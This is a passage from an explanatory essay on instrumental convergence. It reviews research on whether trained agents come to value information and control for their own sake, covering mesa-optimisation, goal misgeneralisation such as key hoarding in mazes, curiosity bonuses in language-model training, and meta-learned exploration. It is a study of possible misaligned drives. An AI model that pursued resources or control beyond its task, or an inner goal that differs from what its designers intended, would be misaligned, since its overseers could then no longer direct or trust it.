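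In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal sees it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. When the estimated difference is t, the true difference averages 1/6 + t/2. This is zero when t is −1/3, so the best y is 1/3. The table shows the resulting chances of survival, along with those of an animal that knows q.

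| Animal | Eating has no value in itself | Eating is worth an extra 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses q at random | 50% | 52.5% |
| Knows q exactly | 55.6% | 50% |

A taste for eating helps the ignorant animal, though not as much as knowledge would. The same taste harms the animal that knows q, because the extra 1/3 makes it eat every time, even when eating is more dangerous than going hungry. So a taste that helps a limited agent can harm it once it loses those limits, and nothing in the model removes the taste.

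Evolution could instead have given animals better knowledge, but Samuelson and Swinkels think this is much harder. A small mutation can slightly strengthen an animal's taste for carrots, while building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on health would take far more trial and error.

Samuelson and Swinkels's examples are mostly about food and sex, so applying their model to curiosity is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, because it is hard to estimate the value of something one hasn't learned yet. But the model doesn't imply that evolution should reward everything useful. Courtship needs no value of its own if an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. The best correction to the value an animal places on an act depends on how badly it misjudges the act when the decision is close, and that correction can be negative. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that evolution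 has probably made people especially afraid of dangers they can't safely learn about from experience, which would discourage some kinds of exploration.

A separate drive also needn't control a capable planner. People sometimes put away a bowl of cashews they still want because they expect to eat too many and spoil their dinner.

### How much it helps to value a means

The model supports the first step of the argument, and so do experiments with learning agents. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a chess program. A reward for winning comes only at the end of a game, so it might help to also reward the program for taking its opponent's queen. But a program that valued queens too highly would pass up a checkmate to capture one.

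Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, measured how much weight a means to an end should have in an agent's reward. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score went up by 1 for each step on which it wasn't hungry, and each meal relieved its hunger for only one step. Drinking added nothing to the score, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

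The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every reward that beat the best eating-only reward penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. With some of the larger ones, the agent avoided thirst much more of the time but ate less.

So selection for eating favoured an agent that cared about water, but only up to a point. In an environment where drinking too much means eating less, a search for good rewards eliminates agents that do so. This counts against moving quickly from the argument about bounded agents to the conflict claim, which requires agents to pursue things like water far enough to harm people.

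Singh and colleagues built their world so that water would matter, but Sorg and colleagues also tested Acrobot, a standard problem that others had designed. The agent controls a two-part arm that hangs from a fixed joint and must swing its tip above a line. The best reward added credit for the height of the tip. The agent learned faster with this reward at all but the coarsest level of detail in its representation of the arm. This makes the first step more convincing, although height helps with this particular task and wouldn't help with most others.

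### Whether training could produce such values

The second step is hard to dispute, since many networks do a fixed amount of calculation before each action, and those that can reason for longer still have limited time and memory. But the argument also requires that the network undervalue information or control, and some limited agents overvalue them. The bird that kept going into the dark room, for example, did best with a penalty for surprise.

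The third step has a more serious gap. In most of the experiments on bounded agents, an outer search chose the reward that the agent learned from. Ordinary training has no such search, because the designer fixes the reward. An algorithm called *gradient descent* then repeatedly makes small changes to the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make actions that led to reward more likely. The network usually has no separate reward function that training could change.

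Gradient methods can adjust an agent's own reward, as one did for the bird that looked for worms, but only if the designer has already built the agent to have one. The experiments therefore show that a bounded agent would benefit from valuing certain means, but they don't show whether training would make an ordinary network value them.

A bounded agent might come to value information and control for themselves through *learned values*. Many learning methods estimate how much reward will follow from each situation, then steer the agent towards situations with high estimates. Suppose that in training, picking up a key always leads, ten steps later, to opening a chest that gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.999, having the key is worth about 0.99. The agent will learn to seek keys, and it needn't represent what they are for.

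Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg compare these estimates to secondary rewards, which animals come to like because they predict something the animals already like. They note that this liking fades when the original reward stops following the secondary one. A network that is still training could lose its attraction to keys in the same way. After training ends and its weights stop changing, the network can't unlearn the attraction unless it can also learn from its inputs while in use.

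A network could also develop something closer to a reward function of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues discussed the possibility that training might produce a network that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. They called this *mesa-optimisation*. The *outer objective* is what training rewards, and the *inner objective* is what the network's search aims at. If both objectives favour the same actions in every training situation, training rewards the network equally for pursuing either one, so a network trained to open chests might end up searching for ways to get keys.

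This would fill the gap in the third step, but it creates a problem for the first. A network that can search for ways to achieve an objective may also be able to work out that keys are useful for opening chests, in which case it would have less need to value them directly. The argument works best for a network with enough foresight to plan how to reach a key but too little to see when keys stop being useful.

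An agent can also end up with the wrong goal without performing any search. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make this point about their own experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which they say don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. They define *goal misgeneralisation* behaviourally, as when an agent keeps its skills in new situations but seems to use them for something other than what its training rewarded.

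### Keys and chests

One of those experiments is an early test of whether a trained agent will keep seeking a means after it stops being useful. The agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. If it had a key, touching a chest opened the chest and used up the key. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, not for collecting keys, though its training also included a small standard bonus for varying its actions.

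During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with five keys and ten chests, the agent can use every key to open a chest, so it should collect them all. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. If there are ten keys and five chests, the agent needs only five keys, and collecting the rest delays opening the remaining chests.

The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. An agent that valued keys only as a means of opening chests would have stopped at five. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned a reward, which made keys easier to learn from.

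They trained their agents by default on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps, so the result doesn't come from memorising a few layouts. But they describe the hoarding without counting the surplus keys, and their graph shows only that the agent earned much less reward on the new mazes. The network was also small, saw only the current frame and had no memory of earlier ones. The experiment is good evidence that training can leave an agent attracted to something that was once useful, but weak evidence about how often this happens in larger systems.

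*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a possible second case. Agents earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster, and they could also pick up shields. An agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. The agent trained on shorter episodes may have learned to value protection more than it should in a long game.

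Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the keys-and-chests task to find out how many of the training mazes must be like the test mazes to prevent goal misgeneralization. Most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, while the test mazes had ten keys and three chests. With ordinary training, the agent kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes were like the test mazes.

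Training may not stop an agent from hoarding keys if the mazes that penalize hoarding are rare. Suppose the best possible score in each maze is 1, the worst is 0, and surplus keys appear in 1% of mazes. An agent that hoards keys and scores nothing in those mazes loses at most 0.01 from its average. If training ends once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, the trained agent may still hoard keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but only that such an outcome is possible.

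They also tested training methods that select mazes where the agent has high *regret*, which is the best possible score minus the agent's score. If an agent opens one chest where it could have opened three, that maze has high regret and the agent trains on more mazes like it. When the researchers supplied the exact best score for each maze, the most flexible method prevented the problem even when only one training maze in 100,000 had surplus keys. When the same method estimated the best score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training on this task. The agent had rarely done well in mazes with few chests, so the method underestimated the best score for those mazes.

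### Narrow habits and general drives

Even clear key-hoarding is much narrower than a general desire for control, because keys are a resource with only one use in this game. If the researchers had added coins that could buy keys, an agent with a general interest in resources might have quickly learned to collect them, or tried them out unprompted, while an agent that had only learned to move towards pictures of keys would have ignored them.

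The other goals that Langosco and colleagues observed were no more general. In the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, the agent learned to run right and usually missed the coin when the researchers moved it. An agent trained in a maze with cheese always in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. An agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. What these agents learned depended on what happened to accompany reward in training. Training could be expected to favour information and control over something more specific only if they accompanied reward across many tasks.

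It isn't always clear that the agents valued anything, either. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward during training. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two parts seemed to have learned different goals, and neither goal was the coin. Saying that the agent "valued the right-hand end" may just be a convenient way to describe a habit, and the same could be true of saying that agents valued keys.

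The difference between a habit and a value matters for predicting harm mainly when circumstances change. If someone locks the keys away, an agent with a habit of heading for keys will probably do nothing sensible, but one that plans to get keys may look for another way to reach them. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent kept its skill at navigating mazes, which is one kind of flexibility, but they didn't test whether it could find new ways to obtain keys.

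Training on varied tasks should make general drives more likely and useless ones less likely. An agent that faces thousands of tasks has more chances to learn that information is widely useful, but it also meets more situations where further searching wastes time. The learned reward in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues stopped encouraging exploration once the agent had found the goal, because agents found the goal in almost every lifetime used to train the reward. A useless drive is most likely to survive when a means was nearly always worth having in training but isn't worth having once the agent is deployed.

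### What should happen as agents improve

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward different from its designer's. They infer that the possible benefit shrinks as designers can build more capable agents. Their planning experiment fits this, since the novelty reward stopped helping once the bird could plan all the way to the worm.

But the conjecture is about whether a different reward would help, and an agent might keep a drive after it stops helping. Animals that know q in Samuelson and Swinkels's example would be better off without a taste for eating, and if they kept reproducing, selection would tend to remove it. Training can do the same only if it continues after the agent has improved and includes situations where the drive hurts performance. If surplus keys never appear in training, a perfect planner that wants keys scores as well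 as one that wants to open chests, and better planning would make an agent that wants keys more efficient at hoarding them.

A clean test would use the same mazes to train agents of different abilities, from those that only react to what is in front of them to those that can plan a whole route. Researchers would then test each agent in mazes where keys were scarce and in mazes where there were too many.

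If the sample-efficiency reply is right, seeking useful keys should stay common or increase as agents get better at planning, while seeking useless keys should fall towards zero. Instrumental convergence predicts the same pattern, because on that view agents seek keys for what the keys let them do.

If the argument about bounded agents is right, hoarding should peak at intermediate ability, in agents that can learn that keys are good but can't work out how many they need. If training gave those agents a lasting drive to hoard, that drive should also persist when the same agents get more time to plan. If new, more capable agents hoard just as much after the same training, limited foresight was not the main cause, and nothing in the training mazes distinguished the two goals.

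It is hard to separate these possibilities by comparing existing systems, because more capable systems have usually trained on more varied tasks as well. Human curiosity is also ambiguous evidence. People plan better than any other animal and are still curious about things with no obvious use, such as volcanoes, which suggests that a drive can survive a large increase in ability. But people are still poor at predicting which knowledge will be useful, and their curiosity may compensate for that.

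## Training language models without curiosity bonuses

A language model starts out as a network that predicts how a text will continue. Developers now commonly train these models further with reinforcement learning to make them better at mathematics, programming and using software. Reward in this training is very sparse. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning and get a reward only if its final answer is right. The standard recipe doesn't include a curiosity bonus, even though this seems like the kind of problem where a learner needs one.

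### Reinforcing answers that pass a check

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this training in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The reward is normally zero until the answer is complete, and designers usually set the discount factor to 1.

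In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, a program checks the model's answer and sets the reward. It might compare the result of a calculation with the known solution, or run the model's code against tests. Yang and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, with making the method popular. DeepSeek's published training method rewards correct answers but not novelty.

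Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, set out one widely used algorithm, GRPO, which works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, picking each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

   advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

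4. It makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change and often penalises the model for moving far from where it started.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be about 2.65, so a rarer success has a stronger effect. But if all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

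The model explores only because it picks tokens at random. Designers can make it explore more by raising a setting called *temperature*, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being picked.

### What the base model contributes

The robot in the twenty-room example had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing every door correctly when it explored at random. But suppose it had seen many similar buildings and could guess each door correctly 80% of the time. It would then reach the prize about once in 87 attempts. It would need no bonus for entering new rooms, because its guesses would already take it far enough to find the prize.

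A *base model*, meaning a language model that has learned from text but has had no reinforcement learning, starts with hunches of this kind. It has read a great many solved problems, so its random answers are usually sensible attempts and some of them are right. Researchers use *pass@k* for the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer succeeds independently with probability p, then

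pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate of one answer | 16 answers | 64 answers | 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 64% |
| One in a million | 0.002% | 0.006% | 0.1% |

At a success rate of 1%, nearly half of all groups of 64 answers contain a right answer for the algorithm to reinforce. Reinforcing it raises the success rate, so later groups contain more right answers. At a success rate of one in a million, the model would almost never start improving.

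Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, with plain GRPO. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, rose from 1.5% to about 21%. On MATH, an easier set, its accuracy rose from 23% to 87%.

The model's average success rate on AIME problems was 1.5%. If its chance had been the same on every problem, 16 attempts at a problem would include at least one right answer about 21% of the time. The actual figure was 8.4%, so the model must have had a fair chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest. A varied set of training problems should therefore help, because the model can start with those it sometimes gets right.

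Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They measure how well the starting model covers good answers by the *coverage coefficient*:

coverage coefficient = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x), over all questions x and answers y

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to question x, and π* is the best policy that training could produce, given the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π* gives an answer half the time, the ratio is 50 when the starting model gives it 1% of the time and 500,000 when the starting model gives it once in a million times. A low coefficient therefore means good coverage.

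Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm of the kind they consider may have to draw roughly this many answers from the model before it learns a good policy. (The bound has a maximum, which is lower when the penalty for moving away is stronger.) Good coverage is therefore necessary for training to finish in a reasonable computing time.

Good coverage isn't necessary for keeping the number of *checks* low, because an exploration bonus can help. A method called XPO adds such a bonus to a standard algorithm, and the number of answers it has to check doesn't depend on coverage. Without the bonus, the algorithm may need about as many checks as the coverage coefficient. However, no one has shown that XPO can run in a reasonable time. Foster and colleagues propose another method that needs few checks and runs efficiently if coverage is good. It draws many answers from the model and uses them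 to narrow down which ones to check.

This makes the sample-efficiency reply more precise. Deliberate exploration reduces the number of checks needed, which matters a lot if each check is a laboratory experiment and much less if a program can do it in a second. But the proofs are about a simplified model, roughly a network in which training changes only the last layer, so the results can guide expectations about large language models but may not hold for them.

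### Rewarding a model for surprising itself

Several groups have tried to bring curiosity bonuses back. Dai and colleagues first tried a count bonus. They turned each answer into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells, and counted the answers in each. Most answers landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

They then rewarded the model for answers that it had considered unlikely:

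surprise = −(1/T) × the sum of log π(token | everything before it)

The sum covers all T tokens in the answer. The surprise is about 0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if it gave every token a probability of 0.5. The researchers capped the bonus at a fraction of the task reward so that a wrong answer could never be worthwhile just because it was unusual.

The bonus raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 48.2% to 50.6% when the researchers removed it partway through training. When they kept it at full strength throughout, the average stayed at 48.2%. Fading it gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the schedule. The 50.6% figure probably overstates the benefit a little, because it is the best result from four schedules compared on the same tests. On AIME 2024, the improvement was 2.5 percentage points, or less than one problem out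 of 30.

Better exploration may not fully explain the higher scores either. During plain GRPO, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The bonus prevented this by giving confident wrong answers a lower reward than hesitant wrong ones, so the model learned to avoid the confident ones more strongly. Dai and colleagues regard this as an advantage of their bonus, but it makes the higher scores weaker evidence that the model benefited from trying new things.

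### Rewarding different solutions

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, had more success in telling answers apart. They summarised each answer by averaging the model's own internal activity while it processed the text. This gives a list of numbers, h, and the bonus is

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over all answers in the group

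Σ records which directions the group's answers already cover, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant the designer chooses. Suppose λ is 1 and the group has eight answers, each with a list of unit length. Seven point in the same direction and the eighth is at right angles to them. Each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8, while the eighth gets 1/2. The bonus works much like one based on a count of similar answers in the group, shrinking as that count rises.

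The researchers added this bonus to GRPO's reward and trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Plain GRPO improved the model's pass@k for small k but made it worse than before training for large k. With the bonus, the model kept or improved its pass@k for large k. On AIME 2024, it did as well with 80 attempts as the plain GRPO model did with 256.

It did slightly worse at some small values of k. This training might help someone a lot if they can check a hundred answers, but not if they ask a question only once.

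Tuyls and colleagues also tested the bonus without training the model. They had the model write a large pool of answers and used the bonus to choose which to check, so that checks weren't wasted on near-copies. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this improved efficiency by over 50% on four of the tests, compared with checking answers at random.

Stronger models generally benefited more, and some weak ones did worse than with random choice. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, the better learner benefited less from a bonus. Weak models probably did worse here because the bonus depends on how well the model can tell which answers differ, and they do this poorly. The method also ran into a text version of the noisy TV problem. It failed when the researchers raised the temperature so far that the model wrote incoherent answers, which looked novel but were seldom right.

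The selection test did not give the model a preference for novelty. A separate program did the exploring, and the model's weights did not change.

### Different words and different outcomes

Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* that bonuses for novel text often reward variety that has little effect on what happens next. For example, a model operating a phone can tap the same button in many slightly different places, and a model writing code can rename its variables.

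Their alternative adds no reward. Instead, the model writes a short plan in plain language before each action. The program uses a high temperature for the plan and a lower one for the action, so the model tries different plans but carries each one out carefully. During training, the program also sometimes shows the model a plan that failed on the same task and prompts it to write one that avoids the same flaws.

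On a set of hard programming problems, a model trained this way solved 73% of its training problems with a single attempt each, compared with 64% for the best competing method. One competitor was random network distillation, the bonus that had done well in *Montezuma's Revenge* but did worse here than plain GRPO. On new programming problems, the success rate was 13.5% before training, 22% after plain GRPO and 29% after the new method.

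The comparison was fair in one important respect, because the competing methods also had the model write a plan first. But the new method also gave the model information about its earlier failures, so variety alone may not explain the improvement. The smallest model Szot and colleagues tried, with 600 million parameters, hardly benefited. A model must have learned some programming to generate a different approach to a programming problem.

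Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found another weakness of bonuses in language models. The checker tests only a small part of what the model knows, so a model seeking novel solutions to algebra problems could forget most of its general knowledge without losing any reward.

They therefore trained two copies of the same model. The first, the *explorer*, earned a bonus for right answers that were also unfamiliar, as measured by random network distillation. The researchers gave no bonus for wrong answers, because the model could otherwise earn reward by writing novel nonsense. They then kept the shortest acceptable solution to each problem and trained the second copy, the *student*, to imitate those solutions. Finally, they trained the student with ordinary RLVR, so neither stage of its training rewarded novelty.

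The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over five mathematics tests. "Plain training" is DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. Each trained version except the longer run had 300 reinforcement-learning updates in total.

| Training | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| Plain training | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| Plain training, four times as long | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| Plain training with the novelty bonus added | 45.1% | 74.4% |
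| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Explorer and student, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

Adding the bonus directly made the model slightly worse at mathematics than plain training did. It also left the model slightly below its starting point on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions. The explorer and student did much better, even compared with a model that trained four times as long.

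It is harder to say how much of this gain came from novelty, because the student also learned from short, correct solutions that the researchers had filtered for quality, and such training can help without any bonus. A student that imitated these solutions but had no reinforcement learning afterwards scored slightly below plain training on AIME 2024, so the filtered solutions alone weren't enough. Punjwani and Goldblum report that results were best at a moderate bonus, which suggests that novelty contributed to the gain.

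In another recent test, a bonus appeared not to help at all. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. One version also earned a bonus of 0.1 for finding a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had found. On questions that required two searches in sequence, the version with the bonus solved 78% within 64 attempts, compared with 81% for the version without it.

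This is weak evidence against the bonus. A memory conflict on a shared computer stopped the version with the bonus after 700 of its 1,000 training steps, so it had less training than the version without it. At step 850, the version without the bonus had also solved 78%. Still, Zhai and colleagues plausibly suggest that a bonus might add little because the model already varied its searches. Before training, it tried about 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question.

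### Whether RLVR only sharpens the model

If RLVR works by reinforcing answers that the model already gives, it may not teach the model anything it couldn't do before. Researchers call this *sharpening*. The best-known evidence for it is a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues on mathematics problems. According to Zhai and colleagues, the paper shows that trained models do better with a few attempts, but their starting models catch up as the number of attempts grows. Punjwani and Goldblum say the starting models overtake the trained ones.

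For example, suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 95% but lowers the second to zero, because the model stops using the unusual approach that the second problem requires. Its average success rate with one attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model almost always solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

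Zhai and colleagues argue that training can do more than this when a model has to use tools. On questions that required two searches in sequence, their trained model solved five that the starting model failed in all 64 attempts, and failed only one that the starting model had solved. But if training made no difference, a split at least this uneven among six questions would occur about 22% of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve a question, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 64 times in more than half of cases.

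The same paper's explanation of the improvement is close to sharpening. It concludes that training made the model favour the existing strategies that more often led to right answers, without adding many new ones.

The programming result from Szot and colleagues is stronger. Their starting model solved only 69% of the problems, even with 2,048 attempts at each, while the model they trained with varied plans solved 73% with one attempt each. Some of the problems it learned to solve must therefore have been extremely hard for the starting model. But the starting model's attempts were independent, and it might have solved more problems if it had varied its plans more than its actions, which made an untrained model more likely to succeed in a separate test.

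Part of the dispute is about what "can do" means. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in principle it "can" already write the solution to any problem that has one. Training that raises the chance of a right answer from one in a million to one in two only makes a possible output more likely, but for anyone using the model, that is a new ability. Limiting the number of attempts makes it possible to test whether the model has gained an ability, but the result depends on the limit.

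A more important problem for exploration is that algorithms like GRPO make no progress on a task if the starting model almost never succeeds at it, as Tuyls and colleagues point out. Bonuses or more deliberate exploration can help most on these tasks, provided the model still knows enough to find promising things to try.

### What follows for instrumental convergence

RLVR supports the view that a learner doesn't need curiosity bonuses when it already has good guesses about what to try. Published recipes don't use them, and adding one directly has brought small gains in some experiments and small losses in others. The leading laboratories don't publish their full recipes, so outsiders can't tell whether any of their models trained with a bonus. But a model can clearly learn a great deal from sparse reward without one.

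This weakens the rediscovery argument a little, because designers built some very capable learners without curiosity rewards. If they had needed the rewards every time, that would suggest that the rewards reflect something important about capable agents in general. The researchers who are now adding them back took the idea from earlier work on games and slot machines, so they didn't rediscover it independently. The bonuses in these experiments reward novelty, variety or uncertainty, but not control, so they provide no evidence about empowerment.

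Instrumental convergence could still be true even though language models are trained without curiosity bonuses. The thesis is about what agents have reason to pursue, and it doesn't imply that designers must reward them for pursuing those things. A base model can do without a curiosity bonus largely because its training data already contains a lot of information that people gathered by exploring, experimenting and writing down what they found.

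The explorer and student also help us judge the fourth premise, which infers what a capable agent would pursue from what helps in training. The student benefited from solutions that a curious model had found, but nobody rewarded the student for curiosity. So exploration can be valuable in training without giving the final model any reason to value novelty for its own sake.

Mathematics problems are a poor test of instrumental convergence in any case, because exploring them mostly benefits the training process rather than the model answering them. The question supplies all the information the model needs, and the model normally has no memory of its other attempts. If it tries an unusual proof and fails, the training algorithm can learn from the failure, but the model gets no second chance at that question. A model whose only goal was to answer correctly would have no reason to take the risk.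 It would have a reason to seek information if it had to look something up, run a test or ask a question before answering, and could use the result in the same attempt.

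## Agents that seek information or control without being rewarded for it

An agent that gets only task reward may still learn to seek information if it can use the information to earn more reward later. This behavior would be more direct evidence for the pursuit claim than the success of a curiosity bonus, because nobody rewarded the agent for exploring.

### Learning to explore across many tasks

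Suppose an agent plays ten rounds on a pair of slot machines, then moves on to a new pair. The left machine always pays 6. The right machine pays 10 every round in 40% of pairs and never pays in the rest.

One pull on the right machine is worth 4 on average, so an agent with a single round should go left. With ten rounds, it has better options:

| Strategy | Average winnings over ten rounds |
|---|---|
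| Always right | 40 |
| Try right once, then go left whatever happens | 58 |
| Always left | 60 |
| Try right once, then use the better machine | 72.4 |

Over n rounds, the last strategy earns an average of 7.6n − 3.6, while always playing the left machine earns 6n. Trying the right machine is therefore worthwhile if there are at least three rounds.

Researchers can train an agent on thousands of such pairs and reward it only for its winnings. This is *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns how to learn across many related tasks. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the need to explore as implicit in maximising reward over several attempts. The best strategy includes exploring, so successful training should produce an agent that explores.

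The table also shows why training might fail. Trying the right machine lowers the agent's winnings from 60 to 58 if it ignores the result, so exploring doesn't increase its winnings until it can use what it finds. The agent also needs to remember the result, and its training has to count the winnings from later rounds.

### Two early systems

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a neural network this way. Its inputs included its past actions and rewards, and it kept its memory throughout each problem but not from one problem to the next. In one test, it had 100 pulls on ten machines, each of which gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability. Its average total reward was 83.5, compared with 77.1 for always playing the machine with the best record so far and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a mathematical method developed for such problems.

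The network did less well with 50 machines and 500 pulls, winning 438.9 to the Gittins method's 463.7. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, it did as well as the method. The network was therefore capable of a better strategy, but training on reward alone hadn't produced it. This is a small example of why the pursuit claim doesn't follow automatically from the usefulness claim.

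Duan and colleagues also trained an agent to find a target in a maze and then gave it a second attempt in the same maze. Its successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second. It sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used the same approach on a much larger scale to train DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. The agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Objects could turn into other objects or disappear, according to rules that were often hidden from the agent. It earned reward only when it met the task's goal, and during training it had between one and six attempts at each task.

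On new tasks, the agent tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. Its score improved with extra attempts on over 80% of the test tasks. On 30 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players.

The agent's success depended on more than the reward. It didn't adapt when the researchers gave it a simpler kind of memory, and it did much worse when they picked training tasks at random instead of choosing ones near the limit of its ability. People could also solve some tasks that the agent couldn't. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in training. The agent had learned to experiment in a wide range of situations, but probably not in every situation where experimenting would help.

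### When exploration appears

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tried to identify the conditions an agent needs in order to learn to explore. They trained a small language model to choose between three slot machines, or to cross an icy grid to a goal without falling into holes. The machines or the grid stayed the same for a random number of episodes and then changed. The model earned reward only for doing the task.

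In the table, 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score of one that already knows the best actions.

| Average number of episodes before the task changes | Slot machines | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Performance also depended on memory. Reducing memory from 1,024 tokens to 256 lowered the score on the grid from 0.67 to 0.12. On the slot machines, the agent still scored 0.55 with 64 tokens but did no better than chance with 32.

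Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears if the task doesn't recur or the agent has too little memory. This is plausible, but the scores don't measure exploration directly. If the slot machines change after every pull, nothing the agent learns can help it, so its score would fall to about zero however much it explored. A higher score could mean that the agent made better use of information it came across by accident. The researchers trained it on records of random play and filled its memory with random play before each test, so it may not have had to find all its information itself.

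The paper also maps where the agent went in one grid. It describes the agent's early behaviour as wide exploration, but in the first three episodes the agent spent 85% of its time on the starting square and the square below. Later, it spent more of its time elsewhere, rarely fell into holes and sometimes reached the goal. The agent could have been searching cautiously, but it could also have been getting stuck and learning from its accidents.

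Most surprisingly, even when rewards in later episodes counted for nothing in training, the agent in the slot machine task still tried different machines at first and scored about as well as before. The later benefit of trying them therefore can't be why it learned to do so.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that when the agent had little evidence, its estimates of the machines' payouts varied almost randomly, which led it to try different machines. This would resemble *Thompson sampling*, a standard method that draws a plausible payout for each machine at random and plays the machine with the highest draw. If they are right, an agent can appear to seek information when it is only acting on unstable estimates.

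On the grid, ignoring later episodes lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. The grid is therefore better evidence that an agent can learn to explore for the sake of later gains, although the agent still did much better than chance without that incentive.

### Language models that get another attempt

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the model wrote notes on what had gone wrong and could read them during its next attempt. This made informative failures useful to the model, which they usually aren't when a language model answers a single mathematics question.

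The reward for a success in a later attempt also counted towards earlier attempts, but was multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt back. From the start, a success was therefore worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. The researchers compared this method with the best ordinary one they tried, which trained the model on the same number of attempts but treated each as independent.

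| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | Linked attempts, first attempt | Linked attempts, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
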